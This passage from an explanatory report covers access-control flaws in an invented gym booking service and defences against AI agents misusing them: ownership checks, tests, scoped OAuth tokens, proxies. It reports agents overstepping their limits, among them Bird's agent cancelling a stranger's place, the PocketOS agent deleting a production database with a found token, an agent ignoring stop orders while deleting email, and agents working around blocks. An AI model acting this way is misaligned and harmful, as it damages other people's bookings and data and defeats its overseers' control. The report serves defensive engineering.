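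The gym could also remove the record number from the request. *API 01:2019 — Broken object level authorization*, a summary of OWASP's earlier guidance, advises developers to use identifiers stored in the session instead of those the client sends. A member may have several bookings, so the session alone doesn't identify which one to cancel. A leaveClass operation could take a class and a date, and the server could look up the member's own place in that class. A couldn't specify B's place. Receptionists would need a separate operation that the server reserves for staff.

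### Rules for the whole service

A developer who fixes one function may still forget the check in the next, and a booking system can have dozens of functions. Three common measures make the service less dependent on developers remembering each check.

Under *refusal by default*, the server rejects every request that no rule expressly permits. Praetorian, a security firm, recommends this because developers sometimes forget checks. Suppose a developer adds promoteFromWaitlist for the front desk and forgets to write a rule for it. The server refuses everyone, including the receptionists, who will complain the same day. Without refusal by default, anyone could use the operation, so nobody would complain. The measure doesn't help when a rule permits too much. "Members may use cancelReservation" expressly permits cancelling B's place as well as A's. Refusal by default can also make the service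 less reliable. OWASP advises an application to deny all access if it can't read its security settings, which would leave the gym unable to take bookings until somebody fixed them.

A *central authorisation function* keeps the rules in one place. Every operation passes it the member, the action and the record, and goes ahead only if the function approves. Some companies use a policy engine, a separate program that does this job for several applications. The gym's rules might look like this:

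```
allow cancelReservation   if record.owner is member
allow cancelReservation   if member is staff
allow createReservation   if record.owner is member
                          and record.date <= today + 7 days
refuse everything else
```

A gym manager could spot a missing rule in this list much more easily than in forty separate functions. OWASP recommends that developers configure such checks for the whole application, and names tools for this in several programming frameworks. But such tools often run before the operation has loaded the record, when the server has received a member's request to cancel a reservation but hasn't yet looked up whose reservation it is. A team that relies only on such a tool will miss ownership flaws, even though it will catch missing role checks.

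OWASP also prefers rules based on attributes and relationships to rules based on roles. In the gym example, A and B are both members, so a system that checks only roles treats them alike. Ownership is a relationship between a member and a record, and the date of a class is an attribute. A central function can't protect an operation that never calls it, even if its rules are good. A mistake in one rule also affects every operation that relies on it.

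*Row-level rules* put the check in the database itself. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, lets a developer specify that a member may delete a row of the reservations table only if that member owns it. The faulty cancelReservation would then fail to delete B's place, even though its code contains no check. The rule would also cover operations that everyone had forgotten. A similar rule for new rows could enforce the booking window.

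For this to work, the server's code must pass the member's identity to the database with every request, because the server usually logs in to the database with one account of its own. If the code leaves B's identity in place from the previous request, A gets B's rights. Many servers also log in with the account that owns the tables, which PostgreSQL exempts from those tables' row-level rules unless a developer changes the setting.

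When PostgreSQL blocks a deletion, it reports zero deleted rows instead of an error. A server that doesn't check the count will reply "cancelled", and A's agent will tell A that the cancellation went through, even though B still has the place.

Row-level rules don't restrict which parts of a row a member may change. A owns record 5209, so the rule would not stop A from setting its waitlist position to 1. To prevent that, the developer needs separate permissions for columns. The rules also block legitimate changes when one member's action has to affect another's record. If A gives up a place in the class, the server must give it to B, whose row A has no right to edit. That step needs wider rights than A has, and the developer has to write its checks by hand.

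### Twelve tests

Developers tend to test whether members can do what they should be able to do. Authorisation tests also have to cover requests the server should refuse. Each of the gym's three operations can involve the member's own record or another member's, and a class inside or outside the booking window, which makes 12 cases. For createReservation and joinWaitlist, acting on another member's record means making the request in that member's name.

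The correct results below assume that the seven-day limit covers waitlists as well as bookings. The last column shows what Bird's agent reported about the real gym.

| Operation | Whose record | Booking window | Correct result | Bird's gym, by the agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| createReservation | Own | Inside | Accept | No fault reported |
| createReservation | Own | Outside | Refuse | **Failed: accepted** |
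| createReservation | Another's | Inside | Refuse | Refused |
| createReservation | Another's | Outside | Refuse | Not reported |
| joinWaitlist | Own | Inside | Accept | No fault reported |
| joinWaitlist | Own | Outside | Refuse | Not reported |
| joinWaitlist | Another's | Inside | Refuse | Refused |
| joinWaitlist | Another's | Outside | Refuse | Not reported |
| cancelReservation | Own | Inside | Accept | No fault reported |
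| cancelReservation | Own | Outside | Accept | Not reported |
| cancelReservation | Another's | Inside | Refuse | **Failed: accepted** |
| cancelReservation | Another's | Outside | Refuse | Probably failed |

The agent reported two failures. The last case is probably a third, because a server with no ownership check on cancellations would presumably accept them for any date. As noted earlier, it is unclear whether the agent made an early booking in the first failure or only said that it could.

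A server that refused every request would pass eight of these tests, so the four that expect acceptance are necessary too. In one of those four, it is June and a member cancels a place in a September class. The seven-day booking limit would normally prevent a member from holding that place, but a receptionist may have made the booking, or the server may have accepted it before the repair. A developer could easily apply the limit to cancellations as well, which would stop the member from giving up the place.

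In the most important test, a program logs in as user B, joins the waitlist and notes the record number. It then logs in as user A and asks the server to cancel that record, which the server should refuse to do. Finally, it logs in as B again and checks that B is still on the waitlist, because a server can return an error and delete the record anyway.

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends running tests like these automatically at every release. It attributes most authorisation problems to developers adding or changing features without working out the effect on permissions, usually to save time or money. A service with forty operations and four cases for each would need 160 tests, which a computer could probably finish in minutes.

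Most of the work in testing access controls is deciding what the correct results are. AppSec Labs, a security consultancy, asks its clients for an account in every role, at least two accounts with equal rights, and a description of what each role should be able to do. If a client can't supply an account, the firm reports the tests that need it as untested. Security Innovation found setting up roles and mapping them to functions so tedious and error-prone that it built a tool for it.

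The 12 cases would miss three of the invented gym's other flaws: the front-desk operation that members can use, the waitlist position that a member can overwrite, and the confirmation that the server accepts before it has offered a place. Testing each case as both a member and an employee would double the number to 24. The cases also don't specify which date outside the window to try. The eighth day is a better choice than a date in September, because a check that is off by one day would still reject the September date.

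### What scanners and AI testers can find

A scanner with no information about the gym can find an operation that works without a login, or a search box that passes commands to the database. With logins for A and B, it can also repeat A's requests with B's cookie and list those that succeed. It can't determine which of those requests the server should have refused, because the gym may intend to let a parent cancel a child's swimming lesson or let everyone see the waitlist.

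NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025) observes that security testers often concentrate on technical vulnerabilities and overlook ownership and business-logic flaws, which are complex and take manual effort to find. OWASP recommends automated authorisation tests for the easier flaws, but not as a replacement for a skilled tester.

AI models might do better than scanners because they can read a policy written in ordinary language. ASD advises software developers to scan their products for vulnerabilities, including with AI, but cites no results. Results so far are modest, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents failed most often because they didn't work out the rule. A service operator could remove that obstacle by giving the agent the test matrix, two accounts and the source code. This should help, but the tests don't show how much.

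A clean report from an AI scan is therefore weak evidence that a service is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a booking system has an ownership flaw. Anthropic's Mythos model found 13.9% of the known ownership flaws in Semgrep's comparison. If a scan with that detection rate finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 46%. At the 59.9% detection rate Semgrep reported for its own product, the chance falls to about 29%.

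An operator could also use Aikido's method and have an agent run errands in a simulated copy of the service. If the agent cancels a stranger's booking in 20% of conversations, ten conversations will expose the flaw about 89% of the time. If the rate is 2.5%, the lower end of the interval for Aikido's result, that falls to about 22%. The two-account test exposes the flaw every time and takes almost no effort. Agent runs are more useful for finding flaws that nobody thought to include in the matrix.

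### Limiting the damage from a missing check

This testing will miss some flaws, so the consequences of a wrong cancellation matter too. Bird's agent could not undo the wrong cancellation it had made.

The repaired function marks a record as cancelled instead of deleting it, so the database keeps everything needed to restore the place, including the time the member joined the waitlist. If the server orders the list by that time, restoring the record puts the member back in first place and Bird back in fourth. The gym would still have to decide who may restore a place. If it let members restore only their own places and let staff restore anyone's, Bird's agent could not have restored the cancelled place alone, but a phone call to the gym would have been enough.

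A confirmed booking is harder to restore. The Hacker News reports that in Aikido's first run, the freed place went straight to the next person on the waitlist, and the class was full again at 12 out of 12. The gym could restore the original member only by taking the place away from the new one or admitting a thirteenth. If the server held each freed place for ten minutes before offering it to anyone, a member could reverse the cancellation in that time without affecting others. The gym might want to skip this delay shortly before a class, so that the place doesn't go unused.

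When a reservation changes, the server could send its owner a message saying when it changed and whether someone else changed it, so that the owner can ask for the place back. Many services send a confirmation to whoever made the request, which would have informed Bird but not the other member. Bird's class was later that week, so the other member would probably have seen a message in time. The message would only have explained the loss, though, unless the service had a way to restore the place.

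The server could also require confirmation before anyone changes another member's reservation. The confirmation has to come from the right person, because an agent can answer yes to an "Are you sure?" prompt. Stack Overflow dismisses any confirmation that a model can satisfy by generating the right words, and recommends human approval or a firm rule for deletions and payments. At the gym, the request should have gone to the member in first place, who would presumably have declined to give up the spot. An ordinary member rarely has a good reason to cancel somebody else's place, so it is simpler for the server to refuse the request. Confirmation suits cases such as family accounts, where one person may act for another.

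Rate limits would have done little. OWASP suggests capping transactions at a level that deters automated attacks but is higher than real customers need. A member might reasonably cancel several classes in a week. Bird's agent would have needed three cancellations to move him to first place, but it needed only one to move him up, so even a limit of one a day would have allowed the harm that occurred. Sechrist similarly argues in *Rethinking API Access in the Age of AI Agents* that rate limits work for human-driven clients, but that the risks from AI systems don't come only from volume.

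An audit log would have helped after the cancellation, though it would not have prevented it. OWASP recommends logging every authorisation event. For a cancellation, a useful entry would contain the requester, the record, its owner, the time and the result. The supplier could then search for cancellations in which the requester was a member who was neither the owner nor an employee. This would show whether Bird's account was true, who lost a place, and whether the same thing had happened to others. The search would work even if the server had never checked ownership.

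An ordinary web server log might not be enough to tell an agent's actions apart. It typically records each request's address and status code, and a GraphQL server receives nearly all its requests at the same address. Bird's booking request and the cancellation could therefore have left almost identical lines. Stack Overflow recommends also recording the prompt that produced each of an agent's actions. That is possible when a business runs the agent itself, as Meta did, but a gym can't see what its members write to their own assistants.

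Few gyms could build any of this themselves, because they rent their software. Men's Fitness suggests they ask their suppliers about logs, rate limits, alerts for unusual activity and the ability to reverse changes. Reversible cancellation and notice to the owner are the measures here that would have helped the removed member most.

### Whether to treat agents differently

A service could offer agents their own API, with documentation that states the rules. An agent that reads "bookings open seven days ahead" doesn't have to guess whether a greyed-out date is a rule or a fault. The API could also offer a legitimate way to get what users want, such as a standing request that books the Thursday class as soon as the window opens. In Truffle's tests, agents turned to exploiting flaws when the proper route was broken, so a working route might prevent some of these attempts.

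Sechrist describes how a GraphQL service can publish a filtered version of its API for each type of user, so that an agent never learns about operations meant for staff. He wrote this for a former employer that sells GraphQL software, though the technique doesn't depend on its product. He also proposes "harm limiting", in which the server labels its data to show what a model may do with it. He acknowledges that AI systems have no shared standard for such labels. A model could also ignore the labels, since they would only be advice.

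Adding a separate API does not protect a service if the endpoint used by the web page lacks the same checks, because an agent with a user's cookie can still send requests there. The easiest way to keep the checks the same is for both routes to call the same authorisation function.

A service's operators might also ask agents to identify themselves. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that engineers have been developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, uses digital signatures for this. The company that runs an agent publishes one of a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the server checks the signature with the published one. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a valid signature identifies the company whose agent sent the request. The operators could then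 log the company's name, apply a different rate limit, or contact the company when something goes wrong.

A signature is a form of authentication and doesn't establish that the agent may cancel B's place. The gym's server already knew which member's account was making the request. The scheme also depends on cooperation, because an agent that doesn't sign looks like any other visitor. It fits OpenClaw poorly because the agent runs on the user's own computer. Each user would have to create and publish a key, and a key from an unknown person's laptop would give the gym little useful information.

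Other operators may prefer to block agents altogether. They can set puzzles meant to be hard for software, look for unnatural mouse movements, or refuse connections from data centres. An OpenClaw agent at home uses the same internet connection as its user, and often a real browser, so the last two methods may miss it. Some GraphQL servers can also accept only requests that match a list prepared by the page's developers. This would stop members from calling promoteFromWaitlist, which their page never uses. It would not protect B, because the cancellation request is on the list and only the record number in it changes.

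Blocking also turns away members whose agents book permitted classes in the ordinary way. A blocked agent may also look for a way around the block, as Irregular's agents did when a wiki blocked them.

The main objection to all these schemes is that an agent working in a person's logged-in browser may look just like that person. A service that relies on recognising agents will miss some and sometimes mistake a fast or unusual customer for an agent.

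The flaws at the gym can be fixed without detecting agents. The repaired function checks who owns a booking, so it rejects A's attempt to cancel B's place whether A does it by hand, with a script or through an agent. An operator with a limited budget should write this ownership check before spending anything on detecting agents.

Server-side validation blocks only actions that the rules forbid. Suppose that at midnight a gym releases class places for the next bookable day, and agents take all of them within two seconds. Every request is valid, yet members who book by hand never get a place. The gym could try to detect the agents, or it could change the rule, for instance by collecting requests for an hour and then drawing lots. A lottery removes the advantage of speed without requiring the gym to detect agents, provided that each member gets only one entry.

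Server-side checks also can't protect A from mistakes by A's own agent. If the agent misunderstands a message and cancels A's place in the Thursday class, the request passes every test in the matrix, because A has the right to cancel it.

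## Limiting the credentials an agent carries

A user can prevent a mistake like that by giving the agent a credential that doesn't permit cancellations. The agent could then book a class for A but not cancel one, even if it misread A's message. An ordinary login wouldn't prevent the mistake, because it lets the agent do everything that A can do.

### Four kinds of credential

An agent usually accesses a service with a password, a browser session, an API key or an OAuth token. An API key is a string that a program sends instead of logging in. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize a program to use a service without giving the program their password. An OAuth token has a *scope*, the list of actions it permits.

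| Credential | What it permits | How long it lasts | Can the user revoke it alone? | Does the log show that an agent acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Everything the user can do, often including changing the password | Until the user changes it | No, the user needs a new password too | No |
| Browser session | Nearly everything the user can do on that site | Hours to months | Yes, if the agent has its own session | Not reliably |
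| Long-lived API key | Whatever that type of key allows, sometimes the whole account | Until somebody deletes it | Yes, unless other programs use the same key | It may show the key, but not who used it |
| Scoped OAuth token | The actions the user approved | Minutes or hours, often renewable | Usually | Yes, if the service records which program holds the token |

An agent that works in a user's everyday browser profile shares the user's session cookie, so the user can't end the agent's session without logging out too. If the user signs in by hand in a separate profile for the agent, the agent has its own session, which the user can end while staying logged in. But an agent that also knows the password can log in again.

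Poor records of who did what seem to be common in businesses too. Kaplan's *How a Long-Lived API Credential Let an AI Agent Delete Production Data* cites a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human from non-human activity in their systems. His employer, the security company Aembit, commissioned the survey and has a commercial interest in the problem.

API keys depend on the user choosing the right permissions in advance. Before Railway, which hosts software for developers, introduced an OAuth login in January, its customers had to find the settings page, create a key with the right scope, copy it and paste it into the other program (Railway, 2026). Some keys don't identify a person. One type that Railway offers authenticates as a whole workspace, the shared area where a team keeps its projects, so the key alone can't show which team member's agent used it.

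### A key for web domains and a deleted database

A coding agent deleted the production database (the live customer data) of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026, and the founder, Jer Crane, described it on X the next day. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that Bird used. PocketOS kept its data with Railway.

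According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It used a Railway token it found in a file unrelated to its task, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single volumeDelete request, and Railway's server deleted the volume, which held the production data, without asking for confirmation. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

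When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover a request to a hosting company. Kaplan reproduces the rule without the word "git", which makes the agent's disobedience look clearer than it was. The agent wrote all this afterward, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

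Crane and Railway disagree about how far Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane claims that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it has full control. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab replies that narrower types already existed. A token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and OAuth tokens carried only the permissions a user had granted. PocketOS had created an account token, the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious.

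Railway is right that its tokens could be limited by resource. Railway's *Public API*, its guide for programmers, describes a project token that works in only one environment. But Crane is right that tokens couldn't be limited by operation, at least for those that users create by hand, since none of the three types was for managing domains only. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a project token for that environment might have been able to delete the same volume. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the user mariocodesforfun asks for a token that can only read data, and a reply explains that tokens inherit the user's own access.

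Other companies offer keys limited by operation. Twilio (2025), which provides messaging and telephone services to programmers, introduced keys that work only for the functions a customer selects. Cloudflare (2026) added a permission that lets a token terminate users' sessions without giving it broader power to change an organisation's settings. If Railway had issued a domain-only key, its server would have had to refuse that key for volumeDelete, and the agent would have needed another way to delete the volume.

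The deletion also harmed the customers of the rental businesses that used PocketOS. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

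Abdelwahab writes that the customer later got all its data back, and that Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster. Crane had believed that the backups were deleted along with the volume, and Railway's documentation supported this, but according to Abdelwahab they only looked unavailable after the deletion.

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that customers now have 48 hours to undo deletions made through the API. Volume deletions made through its web dashboard already had this delay, but the API's volumeDelete call had taken effect at once. The company also delayed the deletion of backups, and Tom's Hardware reports that it promised to reassess its token permissions. In November 2026, Railway's guide still described an account token that can perform any action its user can.

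The 48-hour delay makes a wrong deletion reversible but doesn't prevent it. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's server for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. An agent using this server can still misuse a permitted tool, and one that finds an old account token in a file can bypass the server, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

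An ownership check would not have protected the database, because the volume belonged to PocketOS. Nobody had deliberately given the agent the token, but an agent effectively has every credential it can read. Giving it a narrow token does little to limit its access if the user leaves a broad key in a file it can read.

In July, a newer model caused a similar loss. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database. This time the backups saved only part of the data.

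### Delegation at the invented gym

Suppose the invented gym supports OAuth, and A wants an agent to book Thursday's spin class.

1. The agent's software opens the gym's login page in A's browser and asks for permission to use createReservation.
2. A logs in, reads the request and approves it. Only the gym receives A's password.
3. The gym's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, sends a one-time code back through the browser. The agent's software exchanges the code for a token that expires in ten minutes.
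4. The agent sends its booking request with the token instead of a cookie.
5. The gym's server checks that the token is genuine, is still valid, was issued for this service and permits createReservation. It then makes its ordinary checks on ownership and dates.

The token in step 3 identifies A, but it doesn't necessarily identify the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two arrangements. In *impersonation*, the service can't distinguish the program from the user within the rights the token grants. In *delegation*, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for the user. Giving an agent a password or a shared cookie amounts to impersonation with no limit on the rights.

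To get a delegation token, the agent's software sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents A, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server checks both and issues a new token that names A as the subject and the agent in the "act" field. If the software sends only the subject token, the new token allows impersonation instead of delegation.

The gym can record the "act" field in its log and use it in its rules. For example, it could let A cancel a class but refuse the same request from A's agent. If A's main assistant passes the job to a specialised booking agent, the new token can list both agents, with the booking agent first as the current actor. The standard forbids the gym from basing its decision on the main assistant's entry, which is there only as a record.

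A scope is still a blunt limit, since permission to use createReservation covers every class on every date. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard known as RFC 9396, give the example of a payment of 45 euros to one merchant, which a scope can't adequately describe. They add a field called "authorization_details", in which a program can specify exactly what it wants to do. The gym could combine the two standards in a token limited to booking one class for A:

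```
{
  "iss": "gym-login",
  "aud": "gym-api",
  "sub": "member-A",
  "act": {"sub": "booking-agent"},
  "exp": 1780909800,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "class_booking",
    "actions": ["createReservation"],
    "identifier": "spin-1800",
    "date": "2026-06-11"
  }]
}
```

The first two lines name the issuer and the service that should accept the token. "sub" is the user, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:10 UTC on Monday 8 June. The issuer normally signs the token, so the agent can't change the date without invalidating the signature. The standard defines "type", "actions" and "identifier", and the gym added "date" for its own API.

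With this token, the agent can't cancel anything. It also can't book 10 September, even if the gym's programmers forgot the seven-day rule, as long as the server checks each request against the token.

Programmers using this format can accidentally request more access than they need. In one of the standard's examples, a program uses a single entry to request read and write access to contacts and photos, and gets all four combinations. A program that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries. Likewise, if A wants the agent to book spin and cancel yoga, a single entry with both actions and both classes could also let it cancel spin.

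Ten minutes is enough to book an open class but not to wait for a place in a full one. For longer jobs, the authorisation server can issue a refresh token, which the agent's software exchanges for new access tokens without asking A again. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, considers refresh tokens particularly important for agents that keep working long after the user has left. However, a refresh token is itself a long-lived secret.

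A short lifetime mainly limits what others can do with a token they find or steal. It would have helped PocketOS, whose domain token would probably have expired before the agent found it. It does much less to restrain an agent that has just received the token, because a harmful request takes only seconds.

### Unfinished standards

The standards for token exchange and rich authorisation requests leave a lot for each service to decide. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal submitted to the IETF in April, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across token types, or to classify that actor. One gym might therefore record "booking-agent" and another a meaningless number, and neither could be sure that the identifier belongs to an AI agent. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable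 Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to preserve and check the list of actors when a job passes through several programs.

An agent also has no standard way to discover which details a service accepts. Someone has to tell the agent's developer, for example, that this gym calls its type "class_booking". In *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (2026) proposes that services publish this information. All three documents are drafts, which anyone may submit, and a service that adopts one now may have to change its software later.

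The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, is further along. A gym could run an MCP server that offers its booking operations to agents. The 28 July version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional but sets rules for services that use it. The rules build on OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth that is still a draft. The agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other, so a token for the gym would not work at A's bank.

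MCP also specifies how a server should refuse a request that an agent's token doesn't permit. If the agent calls cancelReservation with a token that only permits bookings, the server should return a 403 error that names the missing permission. This is clearer than many refusals. Railway's API, for instance, returns a success code for a denied request and puts "Not Authorized" in the body of the reply.

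After such a refusal, the agent's software should ask the user for a new token that combines the old permissions with the missing one. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists this gradual consent among the changes from that November. It lets A start with a narrow token, but the permissions can accumulate over weeks of errands. It also relies on A's answer, and if a message asks A to let the agent "cancel reservations", A will probably assume that this means only A's own reservations.

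In the blog post *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, the developer Raj (2026) reports that in June MCP added a way for companies to manage their employees' access centrally, without a separate approval for each server. This is convenient for companies, but individual users such as gym members have no IT department to choose the permissions.

### What a scope would have done for the removed member

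If Bird's agent had held a token without permission to cancel reservations, and the gym's server had enforced scopes, the stranger would have kept first place on the waitlist. The server would have refused the cancellation request even without an ownership check.

If the token had permitted cancellations, it would not have protected the stranger. A scope for cancelReservation limits the agent to that operation, but the agent can still cancel anyone's booking unless the server checks who owns it. Bird might well have granted this permission, since people who let an agent book classes often want it to cancel them too.

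The gym could issue a token that allows the agent to cancel only A's record, 5209. The server would refuse to cancel B's record, 5207, only if its code compared the record in the request with the one in the token. The server would also have to confirm that 5209 is A's before issuing the token, or the agent could ask for a token for B's record. A developer who can write those two checks can write the ownership check, which also protects B from members who don't use tokens.

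A service that lacks some ownership checks may still enforce scopes properly, because it can check scopes without loading a record. But servers sometimes accept a credential for more than its intended purpose. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside attack on Railway in October, separate from the PocketOS case. The attacker stole a credential meant only for building customers' software, but an internal scheduling system accepted it as fully trusted and let the attacker read records of other builds, including some customers' secrets. Railway eventually invalidated every user's sessions and tokens.

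The limit applies only to requests that use the token, so a narrow token helps little if the agent can also use a browser in which A is logged in.

Many consumer services offer no scoped token. Even Railway, whose customers are mostly programmers, had no OAuth login until 2026, and a local gym has less reason to build one. A gym member can still sign in by hand in a separate browser profile for the agent, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends, and log out when the task is done. The separate profile keeps the agent away from the member's email and bank accounts, and logging out limits how long it has access to the gym account. Neither step limits what the agent can do in the gym account while it is signed in.

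## Limits enforced around the agent

A user who can't get a token with narrow permissions or repair the gym's server can still limit what the agent does there. The user can write a rule into the prompt, leave tools out of the harness, filter the agent's requests with a separate program, or require personal approval for some of them. A rule in the prompt is the easiest to add, but it works only if the model follows it.

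### A rule in the prompt

After reading about Bird's gym, the journalist Graham Barlow began adding a rule to every prompt he gives an agent. In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was harmless*, he tells agents to use "only the normal options available to an ordinary user". He also forbids them to bypass restrictions, exploit vulnerabilities, change another person's booking, or do anything irreversible without asking him first.

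Barlow's rule covers both of the gym's flaws and is easy to add. The reports on Bird's case don't mention any such instruction, so the case isn't evidence that agents ignore one. But an agent may not recognise a greyed-out date as a restriction, and one that often sends API requests may treat them as a normal option. Barlow concedes that one sentence won't solve the wider problem.

A similar instruction failed in February 2026. Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the agent began deleting messages in bulk, and that Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Willison describes a screenshot in which she tells it three times to stop between 6.01 and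 6.03 pm.

Yue said the same approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox, she said, was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. If she is right, the instruction was no longer in the agent's context when the agent broke it. Booking a class is a much shorter job, so Barlow's rule is less likely to be lost this way, although an assistant that handles all of a person's errands in one chat can also build up a long history. OpenClaw adds its stored instructions to what it sends the model, so a rule is probably less likely to be lost there than in the chat. But the model can still break it, as the PocketOS agent broke at least the spirit of its rule against destructive commands.

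*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how well Claude Sonnet 5 follows rules in its prompt. The simulated applications had policies such as a maximum transfer or access only to one's own records. Without the policy in its prompt, the model didn't know the rules, and it made a forbidden call in over 98% of the tests that requested something forbidden. With the policy, that rate fell to 13% to 15%, but the model also refused about 9% of permitted requests. All the violations used tools that the agent was allowed to use, much as Bird's agent used an ordinary cancellation operation.

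The researchers designed those requests to produce violations, so the 13% to 15% figure doesn't apply to an agent that breaks a rule on its own initiative during an ordinary task. Adding Barlow's rule to Aikido's ten prompts would be an easy way to measure the rule's effect, at least on early bookings.

### Tools withheld by the harness

The harness determines which tools a model can call, but a list of permitted tools restricts very little if one of them is general enough. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests by their employer, the identity-management company Okta. An OpenClaw agent with no browser reached the test website using cURL, a command-line program for transferring data. In the gym example, removing the browser but not the command line would take away the page with its greyed-out dates, but the agent could still send requests directly to the server.

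Another of their tests suggests that a separate browser profile is not much of a barrier to an agent that can read the rest of the computer. The agent had to search X on a computer that was logged in to a test account, but it opened its own profile, which had no login. It then accepted a suggestion to copy the cookies from the logged-in browser, though the attempt failed for technical reasons.

Some harnesses check individual calls as well as tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, a classifier, reviews potentially harmful calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. The classifier is instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.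 In one example of a call it should block, much like the gym case, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

Under those instructions, the classifier should block the cancellation of B's place, because asking to move up a waitlist doesn't authorise a cancellation. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%, and Anthropic had tuned part of the system on the same 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

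If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. This limits how long an agent can keep trying to get around a block. Bird's agent ran on OpenClaw, so Claude Code's protections wouldn't have applied to it, even though the model was Claude.

### A proxy for the invented gym

A *proxy* is a program that receives the agent's requests and decides which ones to pass on to the server. It runs outside the harness, preferably on another machine, so that the agent can't change its rules. The Next Web mentions a start-up, Arcade, that raised $60 million in June to build a commercial layer of this kind. For the invented gym, member A needs only a few rules:

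```
allow  listClasses, listWaitlist
allow  createReservation, joinWaitlist   if the request names no member but A
hold   cancelReservation                 if the record is on A's list
refuse everything else
```

A's list contains the numbers of A's own records. The proxy compiles it from the gym's replies, so when A joins the waitlist and the server returns record 5209, the proxy adds 5209. It should never add a record just because the agent claims that A owns it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a system that checks an agent's calls against formal rules. The system takes its facts from the service's database, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer has agreed. A's proxy has less information because it can't read the gym's database and depends on what the API returns.

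The proxy, not the agent, should hold A's cookie. The agent sends requests without a login, and the proxy adds the cookie to those it permits. If the agent had the cookie too, it could contact the gym directly. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar gap in *Progent*, where the proxy can't control tools built into the agent. To close off other routes, the user can run the agent in a virtual machine on an isolated network with strict firewall rules, as advised by James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security. A firewall that filters only by address isn't enough for a GraphQL service, which receives bookings and cancellations at the same address.

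Suppose that on Monday 8 June, A asks the agent to join the waitlist for Thursday's spin class and then to move A up. Later, A asks for a class in September. The table lists the requests an agent like Bird's might send, and a few others that the gym's server would wrongly accept.

| Agent's request | What the proxy does | Result at the gym |
|---|---|---|
| joinWaitlist, Thursday | Passes it on and adds 5209 to A's list | A joins the waitlist |
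| listWaitlist, Thursday | Passes it on | The agent receives B's record number, 5207 |
| cancelReservation, 5207 | Refuses, because 5207 isn't on A's list | B keeps the place |
| promoteFromWaitlist, 5209 | Refuses, because no rule allows the operation | No change |
| updateReservation, 5209, with waitlist position 1 | Refuses, for the same reason | No change |
| cancelReservation, 5209 | Holds it until A answers | No change unless A approves |
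| createReservation, 10 September | Passes it on | A gets a class outside the booking window |

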